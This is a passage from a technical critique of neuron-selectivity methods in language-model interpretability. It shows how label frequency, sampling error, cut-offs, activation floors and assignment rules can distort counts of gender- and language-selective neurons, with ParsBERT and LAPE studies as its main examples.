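A more serious difficulty is that the same confounding should also produce masculine and feminine neurons. A neuron that fires only on Russian can't score below 0.99 in the three-language pool, because Russian has all three genders. A neuron that fires only on French never fires on neuter, so it scores at most 0.69, and this lower score ranks it well ahead. The same limit applies to neurons that fire only on Arabic or only on Hindi. The study found some neurons selective for these two languages. If language-specific neurons accounted for the gender count, these should have been among the first counted, as masculine or feminine.

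For neurons that respond more to one language but not only to it, the order depends on the full German, Arabic and Hindi counts, so confounding with Russian remains possible. But the confounding would have to come from many neurons that respond moderately more to Russian, not from a few that respond to Russian alone. This makes it a less natural explanation for the neuter majority than the 91 percent share suggests.

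### Script and language neurons

A neuron that activates more on Russian text may only be responding to Cyrillic letters. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility for LAPE in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They took parallel sentences in many languages and used software to transliterate those in non-Latin scripts into Latin letters, keeping the words and their order the same. Then they selected neurons separately for the original and transliterated text and compared the two sets.

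The sets overlapped little in Llama-3.2-1B, a small multilingual model, although they should have been nearly identical if the neurons responded to the language itself. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, was typically below 0.3. The rewritten text didn't simply activate the neurons for English either, as the overlap with those was close to zero. For Hindi, even removing the accent marks from the rewritten text produced a largely different set.

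Shuffling the words within each sentence had a much smaller effect. Languages with distinctive scripts, including those in Cyrillic, often kept an overlap above 0.7. So the neurons LAPE finds for a language depend heavily on how the words look and hardly at all on their order. Verma and colleagues report that the separation between scripts persists in larger models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which handle the rewritten text better.

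These models were trained on many languages, and the neurons were units inside feed-forward blocks, so the result may not transfer to ParsBERT's output dimensions. Still, a model trained only on Persian should depend on surface form at least as much, since it has had little chance to learn anything else about Russian. If script is behind the neuter majority, that majority should shrink when the gender count is repeated with the Russian sentences written in Latin letters.

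### Tokens without a gender

More than half of the Russian tokens and 98 percent of the English ones have no gender label. Basirat and colleagues don't say whether they dropped these tokens or treated "none" as another category, but another of their results provides some evidence about which they did.

Besides counting neurons, they trained a probe to predict each token's label and computed how much usable information the model's representations gave it. Schröter and Basirat had used the same kind of measure in an earlier study, *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025). Roughly, the score is:

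score = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty (entropy) of the label without the representation X, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains when the probe uses X. A score of 1 means the probe can predict the label perfectly, and 0 means the representation doesn't help.

Gender scores are surprisingly high for Japanese and Turkish, which have no grammatical gender, and for English, which has very little. They are moderate for French, Hindi and Arabic, and about zero for German and Russian. Case scores follow a similar pattern. In the upper layers they reach 0.9 to 1.0 for English, French and Japanese but stay close to zero for German, Russian and Turkish, which have rich case systems. Basirat and colleagues conclude that ParsBERT has learned cues for the absence of gender and case, as one might expect of a model trained on Persian.

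A simpler explanation is that the label hardly varies. The study doesn't describe how it handled tokens unmarked for gender, but the probe probably had "none" as one of its labels, because dropping those tokens would have left no Japanese tokens to score. With "none" included, the entropy of the gender label is 0 nats for Japanese and Turkish, about 0.13 for English, 1.0 for French and 1.2 for Russian. Across these languages, the study's scores fall as the entropy rises.

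If H(Y) were computed separately for each language, low uncertainty alone would not raise the score, because dividing by H(Y) is meant to correct for it. For Japanese, the score would be zero divided by zero. If H(Y) were instead computed from all the languages together, a probe could score highly without using any information about gender. H(Y) is about 0.97 for Russian, English and French combined. A probe that gives "none" a probability of 99 percent on every Japanese token has a remaining uncertainty of 0.01, so it would score (0.97 − 0.01) / 0.97, or 0.99. English could also score highly because the treebank has only 16 distinct gendered words, which a probe could learn to recognise one by one.

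The case scores also fit this account. German case labels have an uncertainty of about 1.35, and the score is near zero. Hindi is stronger evidence, because its case label varies far more than the English one. Hindi PUD labels case on a large share of its nouns, including 2,756 marked as accusative. Basirat and colleagues nevertheless group Hindi with the languages that have limited case marking, and they attribute its low score to a mismatch between Hindi postpositions and Persian grammar.

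If this is right, the zero scores for German and Russian are weak evidence that ParsBERT encodes no information about gender in those languages, because the scores may partly reflect how hard the labels are to predict there. This also weakens one argument for confounding, which is that the zero scores suggest the neuter neurons couldn't be tracking gender.

The researchers may have kept "none" as a category in the neuron count too, but that would not remove the confounding with Russian. In the three-language pool, Russian supplies about a quarter of the unmarked tokens, so the neuron that is on for 60 percent of Russian tokens and 5 percent of others would have an activation probability of 0.18 for "none". Its highest probability would still be 0.55, for neuter.

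## How label frequency affects each selectivity measure

Neuter is the rarest gender in the Russian treebank, with 22 percent of the gender labels, compared with 32 percent for feminine and 46 percent for masculine. Its rarity can raise or lower the number of neurons counted as selective for neuter, depending on how the researcher measures selectivity.

The table shows how a neuron scores on common measures if its category is masculine, feminine, neuter or an imaginary label with a prevalence of 5 percent. In every column, the neuron's activation is above zero on 60 percent of its category's tokens (its hit rate) and on 20 percent of all other gendered tokens (its false-alarm rate).

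| Measure | Masculine (46%) | Feminine (32%) | Neuter (22%) | Rare label (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in activation probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Precision | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| F1 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Average precision | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.124 | 0.111 | 0.090 | 0.026 |
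| Mutual information ÷ label entropy | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.118 | 0.090 |
| Correlation ratio | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Most of the selectivity scores fall as a label gets rarer, which puts neuter at a disadvantage. The two that stay constant can still favour neuter, because researchers estimate them from few tokens.

### Category means and activation probabilities

An activation probability is a share of one category's tokens, so adding tokens from other categories can't change it. The same is true of a category's average activation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) builds a selectivity index from such averages:

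selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the highest category average and μ_rest is the average over the other categories. If we use activation probabilities instead of averages, the neuron in the table scores (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.50 at any prevalence.

Prevalence can still affect selectivity through μ_rest. Suppose a neuron is on for 60 percent of neuter tokens, 40 percent of masculine ones and 10 percent of feminine ones. Averaging the masculine and feminine rates gives a μ_rest of 0.25 and a selectivity of 0.41. Pooling all the masculine and feminine tokens in Russian PUD gives a μ_rest of 0.28 and a selectivity of 0.37, because the masculine tokens outnumber the feminine ones. Averaging the category averages avoids this dependence on prevalence.

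The larger problem is sampling error. The standard error of an activation probability p, estimated from n independent tokens, is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a proportion of p = 0.30, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points with the 4,189 masculine tokens in Russian PUD, 0.9 with the 2,859 feminine tokens and 1.0 with the 2,005 neuter tokens. It is 5.2 points with the 79 feminine tokens in English PUD.

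Even errors as small as the Russian ones can matter, because a search for selective neurons picks out extreme values. Suppose that none of ParsBERT's 9,216 neurons has any gender preference and that each is on for 30 percent of every gender. By chance alone, about 16 neurons would have a measured probability of at least 0.33 for neuter, about two for feminine, and most likely none for masculine (the expected number is 0.1). If the researcher instead assigned every neuron to the gender with its highest measured probability, without a cut-off, neuter would get 36 percent of the neurons and masculine 31 percent. The rarest category therefore gets the most neurons by chance, and its advantage grows as the cut-off rises.

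A balanced subsample of 2,005 tokens per gender would stop these chance finds from favouring neuter but would not remove them, because masculine and feminine would also have about 16 each.

A lead of three points is also very small. If many neurons have real preferences of 20 or 30 points, errors of this size will hardly affect which ones rank highest. Noise could explain a neuter majority only if the real preferences were weak or the errors were larger than the formula gives.

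### Repeated words and shared sentences

The errors are probably larger, because the formula treats every token as independent evidence. According to Universal Dependencies, the 4,890 nouns in Russian PUD come from 1,903 dictionary words, and the 445 pronouns with a gender come from 17. All 49 neuter auxiliaries are the same form, *bylo* (was). A neuron's activation on *bylo* varies with the context, but 49 occurrences of one word are much weaker evidence of how the neuron responds to neuter gender than 49 different words would be.

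Statisticians often handle this by replacing n with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tokens per group, such as the occurrences of one word, and ρ is the correlation between activations within a group. The Russian pronouns have about 26 tokens per dictionary word. If ρ is 0.5, the 445 pronoun tokens provide about as much information as 33 independent tokens.

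Tokens from the same sentence also tend to have similar activations, because they share a topic and the model computes each activation from the surrounding words. Russian PUD has about four masculine tokens per sentence and two neuter ones, so this dependence reduces the effective sample size more for masculine tokens. Repeated pronouns make up a larger share of neuter tokens, so they reduce the effective sample size more for neuter. Which effect is larger will vary by neuron. Pooling the PUD languages increases the effective sample size less than it increases the token count, because the treebanks contain translations of the same sentences.

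If the effective sample size were a quarter of the token count for every gender, all the standard errors would double, and the 16 chance neurons for neuter would reach 0.36 instead of 0.33.

Researchers can estimate the real error by resampling whole sentences instead of single tokens and recomputing the activation probabilities each time. They can also require a minimum number of distinct words. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) searched for neurons that encode grammar in 36 languages and left out any category with fewer than 100 distinct word forms in any part of their data. Such a rule would exclude the 16 gendered words of English PUD. The drawback is that it also removed some rarer inflected forms from their study, such as the Spanish future tense.

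### Precision and F1

Precision is the share of the tokens activating a neuron that belong to its category. With hit rate h, false-alarm rate f and prevalence π, it is:

precision = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π))

A neuron with a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent has a precision of 0.72 for masculine and 0.46 for neuter. To reach 0.72 for neuter with the same hit rate, it would need a false-alarm rate below 7 percent. If both genders have the same precision cut-off, a neuter neuron therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate to pass than a masculine neuron with the same hit rate.

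Precision also depends on how the researcher treats tokens without a gender label. If they are counted as non-neuter, the neuter share falls to about 10 percent of all Russian tokens, and the neuron's precision falls to 0.26. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, varies less because the hit rate stays constant, but it still favours frequent categories.

Measures based on the inputs that activate a neuron most have the same bias. If the top-100 method of Rafegas and colleagues were applied to Russian tokens, the top 100 for a neuron whose activation doesn't depend on gender would contain about 46 masculine, 32 feminine and 22 neuter tokens. Neuter would outnumber masculine for only about one such neuron in a thousand. A researcher who assigned each neuron to the most common label in its top 100 would therefore find a large masculine majority even if no neuron in the network were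 selective for gender. Using activation probabilities instead would assign slightly more neurons to neuter than to either other gender.

The correction is to calculate the precision the neuron would have if all categories were equally common. With two equal groups, the example neuron has a precision of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75, whatever its category. LAPE includes this correction, because dividing each activation probability by the sum of them all gives the neuron's precision for each category in a sample with the same number of tokens from every category.

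Even corrected precision can make a poor detector look good. A neuron that is on for 5 percent of neuter tokens and 0.1 percent of the others has an equal-prevalence precision of 0.98 and a selectivity index of 0.96, but misses 95 percent of neuter tokens. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) similarly found that precision and an index based on class averages rated some units in image networks as highly selective, yet the most selective units had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both. Reporting the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately makes such neurons easy to spot.

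### Average precision

The researcher can also rank all tokens by the neuron's activation, which avoids choosing a threshold above which the neuron counts as on. Average precision is the mean of the precision values calculated at the rank of each token in the category. It is roughly the area under the curve of precision against hit rate.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, express this area in a form that separates out prevalence:

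average precision = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / P(activation > t)]

FPR(t) is the share of tokens outside the category with activations above t, and P(activation > t) is the share of all tokens with activations above t. E is the average over thresholds t set at the activations of the category's tokens. For a neuron unrelated to the category, the two shares are equal at every threshold, so their ratio is 1 and average precision equals π. A random ranking therefore scores about 0.46 for Russian masculine and 0.22 for neuter.

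This matters when a study applies one cut-off to categories of different sizes. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, looked for "expert units" for 1,641 concepts, mostly senses of English words. Each concept had 100 to 1,000 sentences that contained it and 100 to 1,000 that did not. In one count, units with an average precision of at least 0.95 qualified as experts, and the median word sense had seven experts in the model RoBERTa-Large.

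To see what 0.95 demands, take a unit that is on for every sentence with the concept. It can also be on for this many of the other sentences and still qualify:

| Sentences with the concept | Sentences without it | Permitted false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 52 |

In the last row, a unit that fires on half of the wrong sentences would still count as an expert. The study's limits allow these extremes, though most concepts may be far from them. Even so, the numbers of experts for two concepts are comparable only if their samples have similar proportions.

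Ranking neurons within one concept is much safer, because the prevalence is the same for every neuron. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021) used average precision this way in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*. They forced the highest-ranked units for a concept to their typical values and found that the model wrote more about that concept. They left the effect of sample size out of the study's scope. That is reasonable for steering but would be a gap in a comparison of counts.

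In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) avoided unequal prevalence by using 500 texts for each of six languages, so a random ranking has an average precision of about 0.17 for every language. For each language, they selected the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest. Their method can show where a language's neurons are and what they do, but it can't show whether one language has more of them, because the count is fixed at 2,000 per language.

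Average precision is harder to interpret at the low end of its scale. With a prevalence of one sixth, it can't fall below about 0.09, so neurons that are less active for a language score between 0.09 and 0.17, while those that are more active for it score between 0.17 and 1. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) replaced average precision with the correlation ratio, which puts both kinds of neuron on one scale. In its usual form, this is the share of the variance in a neuron's activations explained by whether an example belongs to the category. It also depends on prevalence. For the neuron in the opening table, it drops from 0.17 for the masculine label to 0.04 for the rare one. The study used 1,000 sentences per language, so every language had the same prevalence.

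### The area under the ROC curve

The ROC curve plots a neuron's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random token from the category has a higher activation than a random token from the rest, with ties counting as half. In McDermott and colleagues' notation:

area under the ROC curve = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

The formula does not contain π, so a random ranking scores 0.5 and the neuron in the table scores 0.70 for every category. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) switched from average precision to this measure for that reason in *Whispering Experts*. They searched for neurons that respond to toxic language using 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences, a mix in which a random ranking has an average precision of about 0.20. The two measures behaved similarly in their experiments, as one would expect with a single category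 and a fixed prevalence.

"Whispering Experts" treats every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 for toxicity as an expert. About half of all neurons unrelated to toxicity would pass that threshold by chance, so it would be useless for counting selective neurons. It did little harm in the paper because the method weakens each neuron in proportion to how far its AUROC exceeds 0.5, which leaves neurons near 0.5 almost unchanged.

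The area still has a sampling error, which is larger for rare categories. For a neuron unrelated to gender, the standard error is 0.006 for Russian masculine, 0.007 for neuter and 0.014 for a label with 5 percent prevalence, again assuming independent tokens. With a strict cut-off, more unrelated neurons will therefore pass by chance for the rare label than for the other two, which will differ little from each other.

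McDermott and colleagues argue that average precision is not generally the better choice for unbalanced data, though they found 424 papers claiming that it is. Both measures penalise false alarms, but average precision gives more weight to those among the highest scores. This makes it useful when only the top of the ranking matters, however common the category is.

Their argument is about comparing models, but one of their results may carry over to pooled treebanks. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5 percent positive cases and the other with 1 percent, choosing changes by average precision mainly improved the ranking in the 5 percent group. Choosing them by the area under the ROC curve improved both rankings about equally. When unmarked tokens are included, neuter makes up about 10 percent of Russian tokens and 1 percent of English ones. Average precision on the pooled data could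 similarly favour neurons that detect neuter in Russian over those that detect it in English.

### Mutual information

Mutual information, H(label) − H(label | activation), is the reduction in uncertainty from which Basirat and colleagues computed their probe score, measured here in bits for a single neuron. It can't exceed the label's entropy, which for a test of one category against the rest is 1.00 bit for Russian masculine, 0.76 for neuter and 0.29 for a label with a prevalence of 5 percent. A perfect detector of the rare label would therefore rank below a mediocre detector of masculine.

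Like Basirat and colleagues, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues divide information by the label's entropy, which gives every category the same maximum. They prefer this measure to accuracy because accuracy also depends on frequency. In Latin, their probe's average accuracy was just over 65 percent, about the same as the 65 percent from always guessing the most common category, and the normalised information was close to zero.

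Dividing by the entropy gives masculine and neuter similar scores in the opening table, 0.125 and 0.118. But it doesn't fully correct for very rare labels, since the same neuron scores only 0.090 at a prevalence of 5 percent.

Normalising also makes chance results look larger for rare labels. A neuron unrelated to gender will appear to carry a little information in any finite sample. For an on/off neuron and 9,053 tokens, this apparent information averages about 0.00008 bits for every category. Dividing by 0.29 instead of 1.00 makes the chance score about 3.5 times as large for the rare label as for masculine. The normalised measure can underrate neurons that carry information about a rare category and overrate neurons that don't.

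The division also doesn't show whether a neuron turns on or off for a label. A neuron that is off for neuter and on for everything else carries as much information about neuter as one that is on for neuter and off for everything else. The researcher has to check the activation probabilities before calling either neuron selective for neuter.

Dividing the final score by the entropy also can't correct for the effect of class imbalance on which neurons are selected, because they have already been chosen. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues select neurons for gender as a whole, adding at each step the one that most improves the probability their probe assigns to the correct labels in held-out text. Every token counts equally, so in Russian PUD masculine tokens together would have more than twice as much influence on the choice as neuter ones.

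### Weights of a linear probe

When a linear probe penalises large weights, rare categories tend to keep fewer of them. The size of this effect depends on how strongly the training data pull a weight away from zero. At the start of training, when all weights are zero and the probe predicts each category at its overall frequency, the pull on a neuron's weight is:

pull = π(1 − π)(μ_in − μ_rest)

Here μ_in is the neuron's average activation on the category and μ_rest is its average on all other tokens. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.249 for Russian masculine, 0.172 for neuter and 0.048 for a label with a frequency of 5 percent.

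A penalty on the absolute size of the weights keeps a weight at zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. With a penalty of 0.05, the first neuron to receive a weight needs a difference in average activation of at least 0.20 for masculine, 0.29 for neuter and 1.05 for the rare label. A neuron whose values are only 0 and 1 can't reach a difference of 1.05, so the rare label would get no neurons, even if one of them detected it perfectly.

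A penalty on the squared weights shrinks them without setting them to zero. The shrinkage matters if the researcher applies one cut-off to all categories, because rare categories will have smaller weights. It matters less if the researcher counts, as Dalvi and colleagues did, how many neurons make up 25 percent of each tag's total weight. Halving all of a tag's weights leaves that count unchanged, but setting some of them to zero changes it.

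With a weak penalty and plenty of data, the frequency bias can disappear. The probe's constant term for each category can absorb the difference in frequency, and if a linear model fits the data well, the weights need not depend on frequency. But the weights for a rare category are then estimated less precisely, and random error makes some of them large. The bias can therefore change direction depending on the strength of the penalty.

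Class weighting gives each category equal total influence by counting tokens from rare categories more heavily. In Russian PUD, each neuter token would count about 1.5 times and each masculine token 0.7 times. The weighting adds no evidence, however. For example, the 49 occurrences of *bylo* would count as 74 but would still all be the same word.

Besides selectivity and label frequency, the weights depend on the variance of the neurons and the correlations between them, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note. A neuron with large activations needs only a small weight to have the same effect, and two neurons with nearly identical activations may share a weight that either could have had alone. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) found that its probes generally recovered more information from the neurons they used than a linear probe based on the later version of Dalvi and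 colleagues' work. Weights are therefore a weak basis for comparing categories even when the labels are balanced.

### Directions and corrections

| Measure | Category that imbalance favours | Why | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category means, activation probabilities | Rare | Fewer tokens give larger errors, and selection picks extremes | Balanced subsample, errors from resampled sentences, permutation null |
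| One category against a pooled rest | Depends on the other categories | Common categories dominate the rest | Average the category averages |
| Precision, F1, labels of the top inputs | Frequent | The formula contains prevalence | Calculate precision at equal prevalence and report the hit rate |
| Average precision | Frequent | A random ranking scores the prevalence | Same proportion of positive cases for every category, or the area under the ROC curve |
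| Area under the ROC curve | None on average, rare at strict cut-offs | The formula has no prevalence term, but errors grow for rare categories | Balanced subsample, permutation null |
| Mutual information, correlation ratio | The one closest to half of the tokens | Lopsided labels have less entropy and less variance between groups | Balanced subsample, or division by label entropy for mutual information |
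| Mutual information ÷ label entropy | Frequent for real effects, rare for chance ones | The division equalises the ceiling but enlarges chance scores | Balanced subsample, permutation null |
| Linear probe weights | Frequent with a strong penalty, possibly rare with a weak one | The penalty removes weights with little data behind them, and noise enlarges others | Balanced subsample or class weights, results at several penalty strengths |

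## How cut-offs and assignment rules choose the dominant category

To turn selectivity scores into counts, a researcher must decide how selective a neuron has to be, whether to discard neurons that are rarely active, and which category to assign each remaining neuron to. Each decision can change which category is dominant, even if the network, text and scores stay the same and the selectivity measure treats common and rare categories alike.

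### The activation floor

Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons with no preference at all. Each is on for 5 percent of the tokens in every category. The test text has two large categories, for which the measured activation probabilities come out very close to 0.05, and a rare one with only 40 tokens. The average neuron is on for two of those 40 tokens, but chance produces a wide range:

| Rare tokens that activate the neuron | Neurons | Measured probability for the rare category | LAPE | Strongest category |
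|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,285 | 0 | 0.69 | One of the large ones |
| 1 | 2,706 | 0.025 | 1.05 | One of the large ones |
| 2 | 2,777 | 0.050 | 1.10 | No clear winner |
| 3 | 1,851 | 0.075 | 1.08 | Rare |
| 4 | 901 | 0.100 | 1.04 | Rare |
| 5 or more | 480 | 0.125 or more | 1.00 or less | Rare |

If the cut-off is a LAPE of 1.00, the first and last rows qualify. The 1,285 neurons that by chance did not fire on any of the 40 rare tokens look selective for the large categories, which get about 640 neurons each. The rare category gets 480, the fewest.

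Adding an activation floor of 0.10 removes the 1,285 neurons, because their highest activation probability is 0.05. The 480 neurons stay, because chance has lifted their measured probability for the rare category above the floor. Every neuron still counted as selective is now assigned to the rare category, although no neuron in the network prefers it.

*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a floor to discard inactive neurons, a description that fits the first row. But among neurons that appear selective by chance, a floor removes only those that look inactive. The rest pass, and small categories produce more of them.

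The order of ranking and applying the floor also affects the result. Suppose the cut-off is the lowest 1 percent of LAPE scores, or 100 of the 10,000 neurons. If the researcher ranks first, all 100 come from the first row and the floor then removes them, leaving a count of zero. If the researcher applies the floor first, the 100 lowest remaining scores all belong to the rare category. Tang and colleagues probably applied the floor first, because they found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in the largest LLaMA-2, a full 1 percent of its 2.29 million. Basirat and colleagues mention both steps but not their order.

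A neuron with activation probability p is inactive on all n tokens of a category with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the 2,005 neuter tokens in Russian PUD, that probability reaches 13 percent only if the neuron is active on about one token in a thousand. Almost any floor would exclude such a neuron, so this should rarely affect neuter. The risk is greater for smaller categories, such as the English feminine, with 79 tokens, or an infrequent case.

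The floors in published LAPE studies are much higher than 0.10. Tang and colleagues set theirs at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in the largest LLaMA-2, so a neuron had to be active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, used the same percentile and got 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B.

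Floors this high exclude all 10,000 neurons in the example, but they introduce another bias by favouring categories that a single neuron can cover. If three neurons were each on for every Russian noun of one gender and off for everything else, their activation probabilities would be 0.53 for masculine, 0.53 for feminine and 0.58 for neuter, based on the shares of nouns in Russian PUD. All three would have a perfect LAPE of 0. A floor of 0.515 would keep all of them, while a floor of 0.554 would keep only the neuter neuron.

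ParsBERT's floor is unreported, and knowing the percentile would not be enough to calculate it. A dimension of a layer's output can be above zero on nearly every token, so the 95th percentile could be far above 0.55.

Some methods rely less on a separate floor. According to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang and colleagues build a neuron's highest activation probability into the LAPE score. The paper's own method compares the distributions of a neuron's activations in different languages and keeps the neuron if they overlap little. Comparing distributions would suit output dimensions better than counting values above zero. The method still needs a cut-off, which the paper sets as a percentile because the amount of overlap varies between models.

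### The strictness of the cut-off

A strict cut-off can turn a small difference between categories into a large majority for one of them. Suppose each of 100,000 neurons has a separate score for categories A, B and C, with higher scores meaning stronger selectivity. The scores for each category follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for A and B and 1.5 for C.

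| Cut-off | Neurons for A | Neurons for B | Neurons for C | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 33% |
| 1 | 15,866 | 15,866 | 25,249 | 44% |
| 2 | 2,275 | 2,275 | 9,121 | 67% |
| 3 | 135 | 135 | 2,275 | 89% |

The average neuron responds to the three categories in the same way. C dominates at strict cut-offs because its scores vary more, which puts more of them at the extremes.

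Sampling error alone could produce a difference of this size. A category with 44 percent as many tokens as another has errors 1.5 times as large, and neuter has 48 percent as many tokens as masculine in Russian PUD. If the scores were only noise, neuter would behave much like C.

The wider spread could also be real. The network might have some neurons that respond strongly to neuter words and others that become inactive for them, while its responses to masculine words are more uniform. A lead that grows as the cut-off gets stricter fits either explanation.

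Lenient cut-offs are more informative. Suppose C has the same spread as A and B, but a general preference for C across the network raises its average score by 0.5. Its share is then 41 percent at a cut-off of 0, 49 percent at 1, 59 percent at 2 and 70 percent at 3. This lead also grows as the cut-off gets stricter, but it already exists at 0, where a difference in spread alone produces no lead. A lead for neuter across the whole ranking would therefore be better evidence of a general preference than a lead only at a strict cut-off, although confounding with language could still cause it.

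### LAPE counts at different cut-offs

Most studies that use LAPE take its settings from Tang and colleagues, who selected the neurons with the lowest 1 percent of scores. They also tried proportions up to 10 percent, but only to see how the model behaved without its French neurons. As they switched off more of these neurons, the model got worse at predicting French, while most other languages, with the exception of Spanish, changed little. The effect of ablation therefore holds over a range of cut-offs, but these tests don't show whether the ranking of languages by count does too.

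Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, kept the 1 percent cut-off and the 95th-percentile floor for six other models and 18 languages, reasoning that these values had worked before. Kargaran and colleagues are more cautious, calling LAPE "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds", meaning the cut-off and the floor.

The best evidence on this comes from Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, who counted neurons for 21 languages in four models at cut-offs from 1 to 5 percent. These are some of their counts for Llama-3.1-8B:

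| Language | Lowest 1% | Lowest 3% | Lowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 1,492 | 3,723 | 5,687 |
| Hindi | 781 | 2,071 | 3,199 |
| Chinese | 681 | 1,564 | 2,286 |
| Maltese | 617 | 2,687 | 5,043 |
| Korean | 556 | 1,054 | 1,484 |
| Afrikaans | 455 | 1,966 | 3,803 |
| Swedish | 420 | 1,614 | 3,089 |
| English | 61 | 116 | 151 |

At a 1 percent cut-off, Chinese has 62 percent more neurons than Swedish. At 3 percent, Swedish is slightly ahead, and at 5 percent it leads by 35 percent. Korean drops from sixth place to twentieth out of 21.

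Gurgurov and colleagues' conclusion that languages with non-Latin scripts have notably more specialised neurons depends on their use of the 1 percent counts. At that cut-off, the seven non-Latin-script languages average 706 specialised neurons in Llama-3.1, and the other 14 average 367. At 5 percent, the averages are 2,629 and 2,604. Without Tibetan, the non-Latin average falls to 2,119, below the average for the other languages.

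The likely reason is that languages share neurons. A neuron shared by more languages has a higher LAPE, so a strict cut-off mostly admits neurons that respond to one or two languages. A looser cut-off also admits neurons that respond to a group, such as Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, and each of these neurons counts toward every language in the group. Even at 1 percent, Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons. Chinese and Korean have no close relative among the 21 languages that shares their script, so they gain less when the cut-off is relaxed.

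The same thing could happen in the Persian study, where a looser cut-off might give all four Latin-script languages a large count at once.

Tibetan has the most selective neurons and English the fewest in all four models at all five cut-offs, unlike the order of Chinese and Swedish, which depends on the cut-off. Tibetan's lead does shrink in Llama-3.1, where Tibetan has almost twice as many selective neurons as the runner-up at 1 percent but only 13 percent more at 5 percent.

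There is also little reason to treat 1 percent as a natural boundary. Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1 answer simple questions in a different language by switching off the neurons for the question's language and boosting those for the target language. This worked 42 percent of the time with the lowest 1 percent of neurons and 55 percent of the time with the lowest 5 percent. The additional neurons, all of which a 1 percent cut-off excludes, were evidently useful.

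### Rules for assigning a neuron

After selection, some neurons still respond to more than one category. Basirat and colleagues assign each neuron only to its strongest category. Tang and colleagues count a neuron for every language in which its activation probability exceeds the floor, so they can count the same neuron several times.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, dropped shared units altogether. They studied features instead of neurons. Features are the components into which a separate network, the sparse autoencoder, breaks down a layer's output. They counted a feature for a language only if its activation probability in every other language was below half its highest value. Of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 passed this and the study's other tests.

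A hypothetical set of 90 selected neurons shows how much the rule matters. Forty are on for 60 percent of neuter tokens and for no other tokens. The other 50 are on for 60 percent of masculine tokens and 60 percent of feminine tokens, but never for neuter tokens.

| Rule | Neuter | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest category only | 40 | About 25 | About 25 |
| Every category above the floor | 40 | 50 | 50 |
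| Drop shared neurons | 40 | 0 | 0 |

For the same neurons, neuter ranks first under two of the rules and last under the third. Neuter leads under the first rule because that rule splits the 50 shared neurons between the other two genders.

The assignment rule could only partly explain the neuter majority in ParsBERT. In the example, neuter leads with 44 percent of the neurons under the first rule, but Basirat and colleagues found a majority, so neuter has more neurons than masculine and feminine combined. Even if every masculine and feminine neuron counted for both genders, neither gender could overtake neuter unless many neuter neurons also counted for masculine or feminine. Such neurons may exist, since a neuron with activation probabilities of 0.60 for neuter, 0.55 for masculine and 0 for feminine has a LAPE of 0.69. Basirat and colleagues could rule this out by reporting the second-highest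 activation probability of each neuter neuron.

Because the rule can assign a neuron to more than one language, a language's percentage depends on which total the researcher divides by. In the largest LLaMA-2, the counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, about one and a half times the number of neurons selected. In BLOOM, Indonesian has 47 percent of the total when each neuron counts once for every language it is assigned to. It has a majority, 57 percent, when its 2,823 neurons are divided by the number of neurons in the lowest 1 percent, which is about 4,920 of BLOOM's roughly 492,000.

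The published settings differ in all three respects:

| Study | Cut-off | Activation floor | Where a neuron counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Lowest 1% | 95th percentile | Every language above the floor |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Lowest 1% to 5% | 95th percentile | Every language above the floor |
| *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* | Lowest 5% | 95th percentile | Every language above the floor |
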